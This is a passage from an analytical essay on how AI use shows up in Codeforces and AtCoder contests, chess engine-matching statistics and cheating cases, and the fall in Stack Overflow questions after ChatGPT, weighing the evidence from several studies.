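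There is some evidence that the problems did change. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a benchmark by Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, tracked the Codeforces ratings of o3-mini, o4-mini-high and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro across recent contests. All three ratings fell sharply, by amounts seldom seen among human contestants. Zheng and colleagues suggest that problem setters may have deliberately targeted the models' weaknesses, though they allow that contest styles may have drifted naturally. Memorization could also be a factor. Pan and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 did much worse on Codeforces problems published after 2022, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones.

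Codeforces has never required AI-proof problems. Um_nik, a coordinator who reviews rounds before release, wrote in 2025 that the site's rules for authors contain nothing about them. Some commenters replied that coordinators had rejected good ideas because AI could solve them, and others answered that their information was a year or two out of date.

### Problem G in Global Round 29

The round that prompted Um_nik's post gives clearer evidence of AI use than any of the four measures. Global Round 29 took place on 20 September 2025 and was open to contestants of every level. BernatP (2025), one of its problem setters, listed problem F at 3,000 points and problem G at 4,500, so G should have been much harder, yet more people solved G than F. Contestants noticed that many of those who solved G were beginners who had failed E and F, and the problem setters said there had been a lot of cheating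 on G.

Problem setters sometimes misjudge the order of difficulty, as Um_nik concedes. That could explain a high solve count, but not why beginners solved G while failing the problems before it. The comparison is between problems in the same round, with the same entrants, so a trend in participation or a new policy can't explain the difference. Leaked solutions could produce the same pattern, but someone has to solve the problem before leaking a solution, and contestants reported afterward that AI could solve it.

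The solve counts also misled honest contestants. Codeforces shows them during a round, and many people saw the count for G rising, assumed the problem was easy and skipped F. One reported dropping from 30th place to 200th after spending the remaining time on G. A problem setter had warned Pan and colleagues that if a model solves a hard problem early, people chase it and neglect problems they could solve. In a controlled comparison, this would be called spillover, because AI use by some entrants changed the submission times of others who used none.

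The public record now understates the anomaly. By 25 September, Codeforces had deleted most of the suspicious solutions to G from the standings, according to *When would delta rating of Global Round 29 re-update?* (XG0000, 2025). By 15 October it had also rolled back ratings, according to an update to *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants* (SirOcylder, 2025). Um_nik thought that some of the methods behind the removals were questionable and might have caught innocent people. Such removals also affect the timing measure, which uses only accepted submissions, so the people Codeforces catches drop out of the data once it invalidates their submissions.

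### Enforcement and AI in 2026

Figures from 2026 are scattered, and most come from contestants. After Codeforces removed cheaters from the Goodbye 2025 round, ink65536 moved up from 3,141st place to 3,017th, which implies that the site removed 124 higher-ranked contestants, or 4%. Another commenter moved from 604th to 568th, which implies 36 removals, or 6%. Both rates are higher than Pan and colleagues' 1.8% for Division 2, but they cover only the upper part of the standings, and the site may have removed some of these contestants for ordinary copying.

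By then AI could solve problems that stop almost every human contestant. After one Division 1 round, DNR reported that AI had solved seven of the problems, and that somebody who fed them to it quickly would have finished fourth or better. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an AI system scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems, under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, the best of whom scored 498.27. It is therefore doubtful that setters can keep writing problems that people can solve and AI can't, so the AI-proofing that may have held down cheating in 2025 is unlikely to last.

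Codeforces has also changed how it decides whom to punish. In March 2026, an administrator, Vladosiya, explained why the site had upheld one contestant's ban. Administrators can't see private conversations with AI, so they rely on warning signs rather than absolute proof. In this case the signs included inconsistent code formatting and solving a hard problem in four and a half minutes, a speed that only a few legendary grandmasters had matched. Vladosiya also cited older cheating on the same account, and called the approach the only effective response to a "recent increase in cheating". Sanction rates from 2026 are therefore not comparable with those from 2024, when Mirzayanov described a method based on matching code.

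Publishing the warning signs also tells cheaters what to avoid, as one commenter complained. Someone who takes only the idea from a chatbot, waits a while and writes their own code would show none of them. Chess sites have an advantage because a single game has dozens of moves to compare with an engine's choices, while a contest round yields only a few solutions per person.

AtCoder, a large Japanese contest site, has tightened its AI rules as models improved. When it first restricted AI in its ABC series, which uses standard problems for teaching, AI could solve about half of the problems, according to AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC Due to the Rise of Generative AI*. AtCoder later set stricter rules for ABC and the less standard ARC series, though it saw no significant overall effect on ratings at the time. It left out the AGC series because it planned to give that series only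 problems that AI could not solve. In October 2025, AtCoder extended the restrictions to AGC.

AtCoder continued to allow AI in its heuristic contests, where contestants keep improving an approximate solution, until August 2026. Its *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) banned AI in principle from the short contests from 29 August, but left the long ones for later. The long contests could serve as a comparison group for the effect of the ban, though an imperfect one, because they give people more time to use AI and to hide it. Codeforces has a single rule for all its rated rounds, so it does not allow this comparison.

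AtCoder plans separate divisions in its long contests for people who use AI and people who don't. It is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, which would be the only AI contestants could use. The service would give AtCoder a direct record of how much AI contestants use within the rules, but not of any use outside them.

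## Chess: how closely human moves match computer moves

Chess has the longest record of people adopting an AI tool that came to outperform them. Companies began selling chess computers in 1977, and by 2005 chess programs, which players call engines, were clearly stronger than any human. The best known engine, Stockfish, is free and can beat the world champion while running on a phone. Chess databases hold the moves of millions of games from before and after each of these developments, so researchers can compare almost any player's decisions with an engine's.

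The rules allow players to study with an engine, and almost every serious player does, but not to consult one during a game. Masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with an engine, according to TechSpot's *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. The game record would look the same if a player got those moves from a hidden phone or found them unaided. A rise in how closely human moves match engine moves could therefore reflect legal study, cheating or better chess.

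### Two ways to compare a player with an engine

An engine scores a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Average centipawn loss (ACPL) is how much worse, per move, a player's moves are than the engine's best moves:

$$\text{ACPL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - m_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of moves the player made, $b_i$ is the engine's score after its own best move at turn $i$, and $m_i$ is its score after the move the player chose. The engine match rate is the share of the player's moves that match the engine's first choice. The two measures can rank players differently. For example, a player who loses 0, 0, 0 and 80 centipawns on four moves has an ACPL of 20 and matches the engine on three of them. A player who loses 10 centipawns on every move has a better ACPL of 10 but may never match the engine.

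Both measures depend on the position. Some positions have only one good move, often an obvious one that almost everyone finds, such as recapturing a piece. A loss of 200 centipawns is a serious blunder in a balanced game but hardly matters to a player who is already winning easily. Many researchers therefore leave out positions that are already decided, or convert centipawns into the chance of winning.

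The opening and the length of the game also affect ACPL. If a player plays 15 perfect moves from memory and then loses 20 centipawns on every move, the ACPL is 8 in a 25-move game and 15 in a 60-move game, though the player is no worse in the longer one. Leaving out the first ten moves narrows the gap, with figures of 13 and 18.

One game from the 2021 world championship had an average centipawn loss (ACPL) of 2 for Magnus Carlsen and 3 for Ian Nepomniachtchi, the lowest combined loss in the history of the event. But cynosureChess points out in *Exact, Exacting*, a post on the chess site Lichess, that the most accurate games tend to be short, with well-known openings, early exchanges of pieces and endgames in which every sensible move draws. Measured accuracy also depends on the engine and how deeply it searches. Players who prepared with Stockfish 14 will look more accurate when Stockfish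 14 is used to evaluate their moves, and a move that looks bad in a quick search may look good in a deeper one.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, provide a baseline for ordinary players. They took 10,000 Lichess games from each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1900, leaving out the fastest games, the first five moves by each side and moves made with under 30 seconds left. Versions of Stockfish that could look between 1 and 15 steps ahead matched the human moves 33% to 41% of the time. The rate rose with the player's rating, and the deepest version matched about 5 percentage points more often at 1900 than at 1100. Grandmasters with hours to think should match more often than these amateurs did in quick games.

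Engines also often choose different moves from one another. In the same positions, the deepest-searching version of Stockfish and the strongest version of Leela, an engine based on a neural network, chose the same move only 47% of the time. Someone who copied every move from that version of Leela would match that Stockfish only slightly more often than an honest amateur rated 1900, who matches it on 41% of moves. An investigator who relies on match rates can therefore miss a cheat by comparing the moves with the wrong engine.

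### Chess computers and the Iron Curtain

Early chess computers spread unevenly, unlike ChatGPT. They went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but reached Soviet players in numbers only after 1989. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used both dates in a difference-in-differences design with more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Western European players improved relative to Soviet players from 1977, and players in the former Soviet Union partly caught up after 1989.

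The fall of the Iron Curtain also changed where Soviet players could travel and compete, among other things, so their catch-up alone would be weak evidence that computers helped them. Early chess computers were more useful opponents for a player with the white pieces, and Gaessler and Piezunka found that players improved more with white than with black. This is stronger evidence, because greater freedom to travel would not obviously have that effect.

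Only players weaker than the computers of their day gained from using them, which makes it hard to infer adoption from performance. The computers of the early 1980s were not yet good enough to teach grandmasters anything, so grandmasters' performance would have shown no effect however many of them owned one. Players with access to computers also entered fewer tournaments, probably because they had used some tournaments mainly for practice. Tournament entries would therefore have fallen as computers spread, much as the number of questions on a forum can fall when its members ask a chatbot instead.

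### Forty years of elite moves

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked for the effects of two later changes. In the late 1990s, personal computers became powerful enough to run strong engines, and game databases spread over the internet. In the late 2010s, engines based on neural networks appeared, starting with Google DeepMind's AlphaZero.

For each year from 1985 to 2021, Bilalić and colleagues used ratings from FIDE, the International Chess Federation, to select the world's top 20 players, the top 20 under the age of 20 and the top 20 over 65. They collected the players' tournament games at normal speed, dropped the first ten moves and everything after move 60, and compared the remaining moves with the choices of Stockfish 16. This gave 11.6 million decisions, half of them by the opponents. Their main measure was accuracy, a score for each game that allows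 for how much a mistake mattered.

| Group | Accuracy, 1985–2021 | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | Flat until the mid-1990s, rising until the early 2010s, then level and falling at the end | None |
| Top 20 under age 20 | Similar, with a marked jump | About 1999 |
| Top 20 over age 65 | Flat, then rising | Mid-2010s, on sparse data |

The top 20 improved without a sudden jump. Only the juniors improved sharply at one of the two expected times, the late 1990s, when they could use the new tools while still learning the game. The seniors' jump came before neural-network engines were widely available and may reflect better data, since few of them played much in the early years.

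Accuracy among the top 20 players correlated at 0.75 with the strength of the best engine on sale each year. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two series that rise over the same decades will be correlated. Between 1995 and 2010, the share of the top 20's moves that matched the engine's rose by only about 2 percentage points.

Elite players were also improving long before they had engines to learn from. In the 1910s and 1920s, accuracy in world championship games was already close to that of the decades just before computers, according to cynosureChess. Chessdom's *Gukesh vs Ding Liren is the most precise World Championship* (2024) reports an analysis of every championship since 1886 in which accuracy generally rises over time. So part of the rise since 1985 might have happened without engines, through better books, coaching and competition.

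A player's known use of AI may barely change how closely his moves match a computer's. In 2019 Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said it had made him a very different player, and he went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020. Yet his accuracy in 2018 and 2019 did not quite reach its 2012 and 2013 peak. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that engines were already so far ahead of humans by then that a stronger one had little to add. In Go, by contrast, the best program before AlphaZero's predecessors was much weaker than top professionals. They cite research in which the quality of professional play rose soon after a strong free program came out in 2017, while Korean players doing military service, who had no access to it, did not improve significantly.

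*Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, a conference abstract analyzing 2.8 million elite decisions, instead reports substantial improvements at both milestones, with adult players gaining most from neural networks and younger players from personal computers and the internet. It does not describe its methods, so the reason it disagrees with the larger study can only be inferred. The larger study's introduction still makes nearly the same claim about the two milestones, although its own results contradict it. This suggests that the smaller analysis was an earlier stage of the same project, and that the improvement at the second milestone disappeared when the team added data or changed the model.

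Much of the difference could come from a few years of data. Accuracy fell among the top players and juniors in 2020 and 2021, when faster games had become common and the pandemic had moved many tournaments online. A dataset that ended in 2019 might show a late rise that one ending in 2021 would not. The larger study deserves more weight because the team registered its hypothesis in advance, published its data, and checked its models by fitting them to games played with one color and predicting games played with the other. But its dates for the top 20 are uncertain, because when the team modeled that group alone, a break in the mid-2000s fit about as well as a decline in the late 2010s.

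### More draws after 2020

Engine use may affect game results as well as move quality. Strong players draw with each other more often than weak players do, so a rise in draws can mean that everyone has become stronger. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) examined 3.9 million in-person games at normal speed, played between March 2015 and November 2023 by people rated 1500 or above. From 2015 to early 2020, about 24% of games were draws, with almost no trend. After the Covid interruption, the share was about 28% and stayed there.

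Ratings barely changed over the same period, with the median falling from 1951 to 1928. Players could still have improved overall, because chess ratings, like those on Codeforces, are relative. Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimated how much stronger players had become by finding the pre-Covid rating that matched the same results. A player rated 2000 after Covid drew about as often as one rated 2144 before it, and a player rated 1700 about as often as one rated 1906. The draw rate also rose among pairs of players who had met in both periods with the same colors.

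Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest Stockfish 12 as the cause. Released in September 2020, it was the first version of Stockfish to use a neural network and was about 130 rating points stronger than the previous version. Players' ranks did not reshuffle afterward. If only some players had benefited, they should have climbed past the others, so Ben-Moshe and Genesove take this as a sign that players at all levels adopted the new engines. But they have no data on who used an engine, and any cause that affected everyone alike would also have left the ranks unchanged.

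The timing is the main weakness. The engine came out in the middle of the Covid interruption, which the study dates from March 2020 to August 2021, so any shift in the series could also reflect other changes in those 18 months. Players may have become more cautious, or changed how they prepared after so much online chess. A comparison group would help, but one is hard to find because the engine was free to everyone.

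Before Covid, the draw rate at a given rating was already rising by about 0.2 percentage points a year in the full sample and 0.4 among the repeated pairs. The midpoints of the two periods are about five years apart, so extending this trend would explain roughly 1 point of the 4-point rise in the full sample and about 2 of the 4 points among repeated pairs. It would not explain why the draw rate was above its previous monthly record in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020.

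Frozen ratings may explain more. Young players kept improving during the pandemic, but their ratings stood still because there were few official games, a problem that the computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2022). A teenager rated 1700 in late 2021 might have played like someone rated 1850 and drawn games as often. This would produce larger gaps at lower ratings, as the study found. In 2024 FIDE raised low ratings to correct for deflation, adding 120 points at 1700 but none at 2000 and above. If those corrections were about right, frozen ratings could account for much of the gap at 1700 but not the 144-point gap at 2000. Engines may also have helped the young players improve.

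### The Niemann dispute

In September 2022 Carlsen lost to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, at the Sinquefield Cup, an in-person tournament. Carlsen then withdrew, which Silver (2022), in *The Carlsen-Niemann Affair*, describes as an unspoken accusation of cheating. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Cheating Scandal Rocking the Chess World* reports that Niemann admitted to having cheated online but said he had not done so since he was caught almost three years earlier. Chess.com, the largest chess site, disputed this. Its investigators concluded that he had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, according to Front Office Sports' *Report Alleges Chess Grandmaster Cheated in Over 100 Games*.

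Online cheating does not show that Niemann cheated against Carlsen, so amateurs searched his other games for signs of engine use. ChessBase's *The Hans Niemann case* describes how a Chess.com user known as Gambit-man ran more than 400 of them, from three years of play, through Let's Check, a feature of the ChessBase software that gives each player an "engine correlation" score. ChessBase's *Let's Check* explains that a move counts as a match if it agrees with the choice of any one of several engines, so the score is not the rate at which a player matches a single engine.

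This raises the score a great deal. If a player matches each engine with probability $p$, and the $k$ engines choose independently, the chance of matching at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a move counts as a match when any engine chooses it, a player who matches each engine on 40% of moves would score 64% with two engines, 78% with three and 92% with five, assuming the matches are independent. In practice these figures are upper limits, because engines often agree with one another. If all the engines always chose the same move, the score would stay at 40% however many there were.

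The agreement rates from McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg allow a rough estimate of how often players match at least one of two engines that sometimes agree. Players rated 1900 matched the deepest Stockfish on 41% of moves and the strongest Leela on 46%. If the two engines had chosen independently, the players would have matched at least one of them on 68% of moves. The engines actually agreed in 47% of positions. If players find the shared move in 60% of those positions, they match both engines on 28% of all moves. The combined rate is then 41 + 46 − 28 = 59%, which is still far above either single rate, with no cheating involved.

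The number of engines may also vary from game to game. Silver (2022) writes in *Let's Check Engine Correlation* that Let's Check started as a way to distribute computer analysis. If users add engines each time they examine a game, a much-discussed game will have more engines to match than an obscure one, so suspicion alone could raise a player's score.

An honest player who gets a very high score in 1% of games should have about four such scores in 400 games. Showing only those four games would make an ordinary record look suspicious, so a player's scores should be compared with other players' scores computed in the same way. ChessBase found the results unexpected when it ran Let's Check on every game of the 2022 Sinquefield Cup. Its article is subtitled *The elite are better than you know*, which suggests that Niemann was not the only player with high scores.

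ChessBase's *Statistical analysis of the games of Hans Niemann* (2022) presents the work of another amateur, a Brazilian streamer and data analyst who used a different method and concluded that Niemann's play after 2018 was "not compatible with" a rating of 2700. An unusual style or rapid improvement can also cause such a mismatch, so interpreting it requires a model of how much honest players of the same strength vary.

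### Allowing for the player and the position

Regan's method supplies such a model. FIDE has used his work in cheating cases involving the grandmasters Sébastien Feller and Igor Rausis, according to ChessBase. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, describes Regan's approach as a model of fallible choice that accounts for both the difficulty of a position and the strength of the player. In simplified form, the model estimates for each position $i$ the probability $p_i$ that an honest player with a given rating would choose the engine's move. It then compares the number of matches $M$ with the number it expects:

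$$z = \frac{M - \sum_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

A $z$ of 1 means the player is one standard deviation above expectation, which is common, while a $z$ of 5 is extremely rare by chance.

Suppose two players with the same rating each match the engine on 70 moves out of 100, and honest players of their strength find the engine's move 90% of the time in easy positions and 30% of the time in hard ones. The first player had 60 easy positions and 40 hard ones, so the expected number of matches is 66, and 70 gives a $z$ of 1.1. The second had 20 easy positions and 80 hard ones, so the expected number is 42, and 70 gives a $z$ of 6.5. The plain match rate is the same for both players. The expected number also depends on the player's rating, since a score that is normal for a grandmaster would be extremely unusual for a beginner.

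In his slides, Regan takes "comfortable satisfaction", the legal standard used by the Court of Arbitration for Sport, to mean odds of between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. These odds have to allow for how many players the investigator tested, because a result that happens by chance once in 1,000 times will turn up about ten times among 10,000 honest players. The model also depends on accurate ratings, which is why Regan had to estimate the real strength of young players during the pandemic.

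The method will miss some cheats. Regan writes that he has accepted lower sensitivity in exchange for results that he can explain and that hold up under varied conditions. Keren cites research showing that a few well-timed engine moves can have a disproportionate effect on the outcome of a game. Two such moves in a 40-move game raise the match rate by at most 5 percentage points, while it varies by about 8 points from game to game by chance alone. An investigator would need many games, or other evidence, to detect the cheating.

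In 2026, FIDE ruled on a case about the misuse of simpler statistics. Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik had spent years publishing figures that implied other players were cheating online. According to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), its Fair Play Commission found that he relied mainly on winning streaks, game accuracy and performance ratings, which express a player's results over a set of games as a rating. Three experts, including Regan, told the commission that accuracy and performance ratings are unreliable for proving misconduct. One of them, David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were normal. Kramnik maintained that his statistics were reliable and said he had offered them for independent review. FIDE suspended him for at least a year, according to ABC News' *Chess federation suspends former world champion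 who accused Naroditsky of cheating* (2026).

### Accounts closed for cheating

Chess.com publishes the largest current counts of detected cheating. It closed 412,200 accounts for fair-play violations in the first quarter of 2026, including those of 40 titled players, according to *The Board Report* (2026). In the same quarter of 2025 it closed about 314,000, including those of 34 titled players, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. Total closures rose 31% in a year.

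Growth can explain most of the rise. Over the same year, new registrations rose by 24%, daily users by 18% and games by about 15%. New accounts matter most because, according to *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month*, nearly 40% of closed accounts are no more than two weeks old. More newcomers would produce more closures even if nobody became more likely to cheat. Closures per daily user rose by about 12%.

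The share of active users whose accounts are closed for cheating is a better measure than the raw count. Chess.com closed the accounts of 0.48% of active users in December 2025 and 0.52% in January 2026, according to its January *Fair Play Update* (2026). But like sanction rates in programming contests, this share depends on both how many people cheat and how many the site catches. It also counts accounts rather than people, and a banned player can open another.

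Chess.com has also tried to estimate undetected cheating in Titled Tuesday, its weekly event for titled players. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* describes a model that counts how often players did better than expected over a year, beyond what chance would produce. Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6% of the 674 players who overperformed at least once for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7% of the 3,666 who never did.

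Overperformers were about five times as likely as other players to lose their accounts. However, the percentages work out to about 24 closures among overperformers and 26 among everyone else, so about half of the cheats that Chess.com caught had never done well enough to stand out. More than 96% of overperformers kept their accounts.

In September 2025 Chess.com began requiring all players in prize events to use its monitoring software, Proctor. Its November *Fair Play Update* (2025) reports significantly fewer cheating cases in those events since then. All but a couple of the 16 titled players Chess.com banned that November had cheated in ordinary games, where Proctor is not required.

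## Stack Overflow: the fall in questions and visits

AI use shows up on Stack Overflow mainly as a drop in new questions, whereas in chess and programming contests it shows up in the moves people play and the code they submit. Stack Overflow opened to the public in 2008. A member posts a question with up to five tags, such as "python", and other members write answers and vote on the question and its answers. Anyone can count the posts through the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, the company's public query page.

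### The count before and after ChatGPT

*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, gives these monthly counts from a query on data up to 24 October 2026.

| Month | New questions | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | 100% |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released on the 30th) | 109,120 | 53% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 8.6% |
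| December 2025 | 4,166 | 2.0% |
| September 2026 | 969 | 0.5% |

The count nearly halved in the almost nine years before ChatGPT existed. It then fell by 84% in 25 months, and by 95% of what remained in the next 21 months.

The monthly number of questions peaked in March 2014, so starting there makes the early decline look a little steeper than it was. The yearly total peaked in 2016 at 2.18 million, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. It then fell by about 8% a year until 2022, before falling 41% in 2023, 49% in 2024 and 73% in 2025, when the site received 108,981 questions.

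Estimating the shortfall from this series alone requires choosing which earlier trend to extend. One candidate is the decline of 8% a year. Another is the decline of about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, though the site was unusually busy in 2020, when programmers were working from home. The 2023 total was 36% below the slower trend and 30% below the faster one. By 2025 the shortfalls were 90% and 87%, so the choice of trend now makes little difference.

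### Causes other than AI

The most common alternative explanation is moderation. *Stack overflow is almost dead*, in the software engineering newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, dates the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing questions faster and removing more that they judged low-quality. Its writer stopped asking questions around then because the site felt unwelcoming. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users ran into an obstacle, such as closure, no response or unexplained downvotes. Online commenters summarized by KIberblick also complain of a rough tone and of moderators closing questions as duplicates.

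Moderation may well explain much of the long decline, but it explains the break poorly, because it had been strict for years and the site still received 1.3 million questions in 2022. Duplicates are also too few to matter much. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) cites an estimate that they make up about 3% of posts.

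Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts within a week of ChatGPT's release. Most of the posts it removed would not have existed without ChatGPT, so the ban probably did little to push the number of posts below its earlier trend.

Programmers could also have moved to other forums. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) acknowledge in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* that a large rival appearing at the same time could explain their results, but they do not identify one. Reddit's programming boards were an obvious destination, but they found no detectable change in posting there. Many open-source projects now take questions on GitHub or on their own forums, which may account for some of the gradual decline.

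Search engines bring many visitors to the site, and Stack Overflow (2023) said that changes in search algorithms affect its traffic. Gergely reports in *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?* that search traffic to the site fell 14% in a year. This drop is hard to treat as a cause separate from AI use, because someone who asks a chatbot skips the search that would have led to Stack Overflow.

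AI may have caused some of the decline before ChatGPT. *Stack Overflow is ChatGPT Casualty*, by the web traffic firm Similarweb, dates the fall in visits to the beginning of 2022 and suggests that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, was partly responsible. If so, subtracting the pre-ChatGPT trend also removes some of the effect of AI.

### Four comparison sites

Del Rio-Chanona, who also led *AI and jobs*, and her two co-authors made the best-known attempt to separate ChatGPT from these other causes. They counted weekly posts, meaning questions and answers together, on Stack Overflow and on four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less:

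- Mathematics Stack Exchange, for university-level mathematics, and MathOverflow, for research mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams at the time.
- The Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese equivalent. Both cover programming, but OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China.

The regression has the same form as the one in the first section, but uses five sites instead of the forums and weeks instead of months. $D_{st}$ equals 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of the release and 0 otherwise. The data run from January 2022 to the end of May 2023, with 48 weeks before the release and 25 after it. The difference-in-differences estimate, $\delta$, is −0.163, a fall of $1 - e^{-0.163}$, or 15%. The standard error implies a range of roughly 5% to 24%.

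That 15% is an average over the 25 weeks. The 25% the paper is known for comes from a second version of the model, which has a separate $\delta$ for each week. The gap between Stack Overflow and the other sites widened steadily from about eight weeks after the release and leveled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. The two figures are compatible, because an effect that climbed evenly from zero to 25% over 20 weeks and then held for five would average 15%.

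The preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023), gives an average fall of 16% in its abstract. It also reports a fall of about 25% by the end of the study period, so the estimate did not grow from 16% to 25% before publication. The average did change slightly, from 15.6% in the preprint to 15.0% in the published paper, along with changes in method. The preprint's data began in 2019, its model gave each site its own time trend, and it used a slightly different transformation of the counts.

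The average estimate is similar if the data start in 2019, and the result also holds without the Russian and Chinese sites. If people on the comparison sites also used ChatGPT, for example through virtual private networks, the estimate would be too small, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat the 25% as a lower bound. But Stack Overflow is the only treated site, so the estimate would also include the effect of any other event that affected only Stack Overflow that winter.

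The average fall in questions alone is only 10%, and the standard error is large enough that there may have been no fall. The larger figure includes answers, which fall automatically when there are fewer questions to answer. A programmer who wrote fewer answers for that reason may not have used AI.

Survey data suggest that each user cut back only a little. In Stack Overflow's 2023 developer survey, ChatGPT users were about 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute weekly than otherwise similar non-users. People who had left the site were less likely to see the survey, so the true difference is probably larger.

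### Python against R, and one winter against another

Gallea (2023), in *From Mundane to Meaningful*, compared Stack Overflow questions about Python and R. Python is one of the most popular programming languages, and ChatGPT had a great deal of Python code to learn from. R, a language for statistics, is less common, and according to anecdotal reports ChatGPT was worse at it. After ChatGPT's release, weekly questions fell by 21.2% for Python, from 5,212 to 4,108, and by 15.8% for R, from 1,051 to 885.

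Gallea subtracted R's fall in weekly questions from Python's, which gives 938 a week, or 18% of Python's earlier level. This comparison has the problem of scale described in the first section, because Python started with five times as many questions. If Python's questions had fallen in the same proportion as R's, there would have been 4,388 a week, and the actual figure of 4,108 is only 6% lower. The standard errors are also unreliable, because they treat each language as a separate group and there are only two.

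The 6% measures only how much more ChatGPT affected Python than R. Some of R's own fall was probably also due to ChatGPT, and some to Christmas, which came in the later period. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' comparison of 69 languages is more convincing. Posts about languages with more GitHub projects, and so more training data, generally fell more (the correlation was −0.45). Strict moderation or a post-pandemic decline would not obviously produce that pattern.

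Burtch and colleagues, at Boston University, compared Stack Overflow with itself, so they did not need to find an unaffected site. For the 50 most popular tags, they compared the change in questions around 30 November 2022 with the change around the same date in 2021, when ChatGPT was not yet available. This comparison does not remove the effects of other events in the later winter, such as layoffs at technology companies. They found a marked fall in questions, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put at about 20% within 15 weeks. Questions fell most under tags for self-contained coding, such as Python and CSS, and changed little under tags for systems that depend on a company's private setup, such as Docker and Amazon Web Services.

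These studies used different comparisons, and all found a larger fall in the first six months where ChatGPT was more capable. That is good evidence that ChatGPT caused some of the fall. The size of the effect is less certain, and the 25% figure is best read as an estimate for posts in the spring of 2023, not for questions since then.

### What people still ask

If programmers took their routine questions to AI, the questions left on Stack Overflow should be less routine. Neha Sharma of Wharton and Simin Li of Tulane University tested this, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. They analyzed 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 and called a question novel if its combination of tags had never appeared before. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month.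 The net loss was about 9,000 questions a month, roughly 7% of the total. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

The rise in the novel share is notable because one would expect the share to fall gradually as questions use up tag combinations. But it can also rise mechanically, since new products bring new tags and questions with more tags are more likely to have an unused combination.

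The remaining questions are also longer. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), a study from Graz University of Technology, compared the year around ChatGPT's release with the year before. It found that the average question, which had been steady at about 39 lines, grew 11.5% to about 43.5 lines within six months. Longer questions are not necessarily harder, since users may paste in a chatbot's failed attempt, and a chatbot can pad out a simple question.

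The Graz team therefore trained a classifier to rate difficulty, using 2,360 tasks from the practice site LeetCode. After the release, the estimated probability that a question was of medium difficulty rose and the probability that it was easy fell, with no clear trend for hard questions. The classifier was nearly perfect on held-out LeetCode tasks, but the data included each task in four programming languages. Unless the team kept all four versions of a task on the same side of the train-test split, the classifier had probably seen the test tasks in another language. LeetCode tasks are also puzzles with known answers, which differ from requests for help with broken code.

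*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks the change over three years. An AI model sorted 54,600 questions, mostly about Python, into three levels. Basic questions fell from about 33% to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Popular topics also lost share to rare ones, a shift that did not occur from 2019 to 2022.

These are shares of a total that was falling sharply. If the whole site had the same mix as the sample, basic questions fell 99%, from about 36,000 in November 2022 to about 280 in December 2025, and advanced questions fell 86%, from about 16,000 to 2,200. Average difficulty therefore rose mainly because basic questions fell faster than advanced ones. That difference still helps to identify the cause, because AI could answer easy questions first, whereas an unfriendly site would not obviously lose them faster than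 hard ones. But strict moderators do discourage beginners, who ask most of the basic questions, so the difference does not entirely rule out unfriendliness as the cause.

### Who left

Researchers disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after the release, and concluded that newer members were leaving. By contrast, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts fell least among first-time users. Relative to the comparison sites, their posts fell by 8%, compared with about 22% for people with 1 to 100 earlier posts and 15% for those with more than 100. The studies define new users differently and use different comparisons, and neither resolves the conflict.

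Over a longer period, newcomers seem to have stayed for less time. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a preprint from Beijing Normal University on seven communities in the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow. On the sites whose questions AI handles best, a newcomer's chance of still taking part after a year dropped by almost 50% after ChatGPT's release, while regulars' participation hardly changed.

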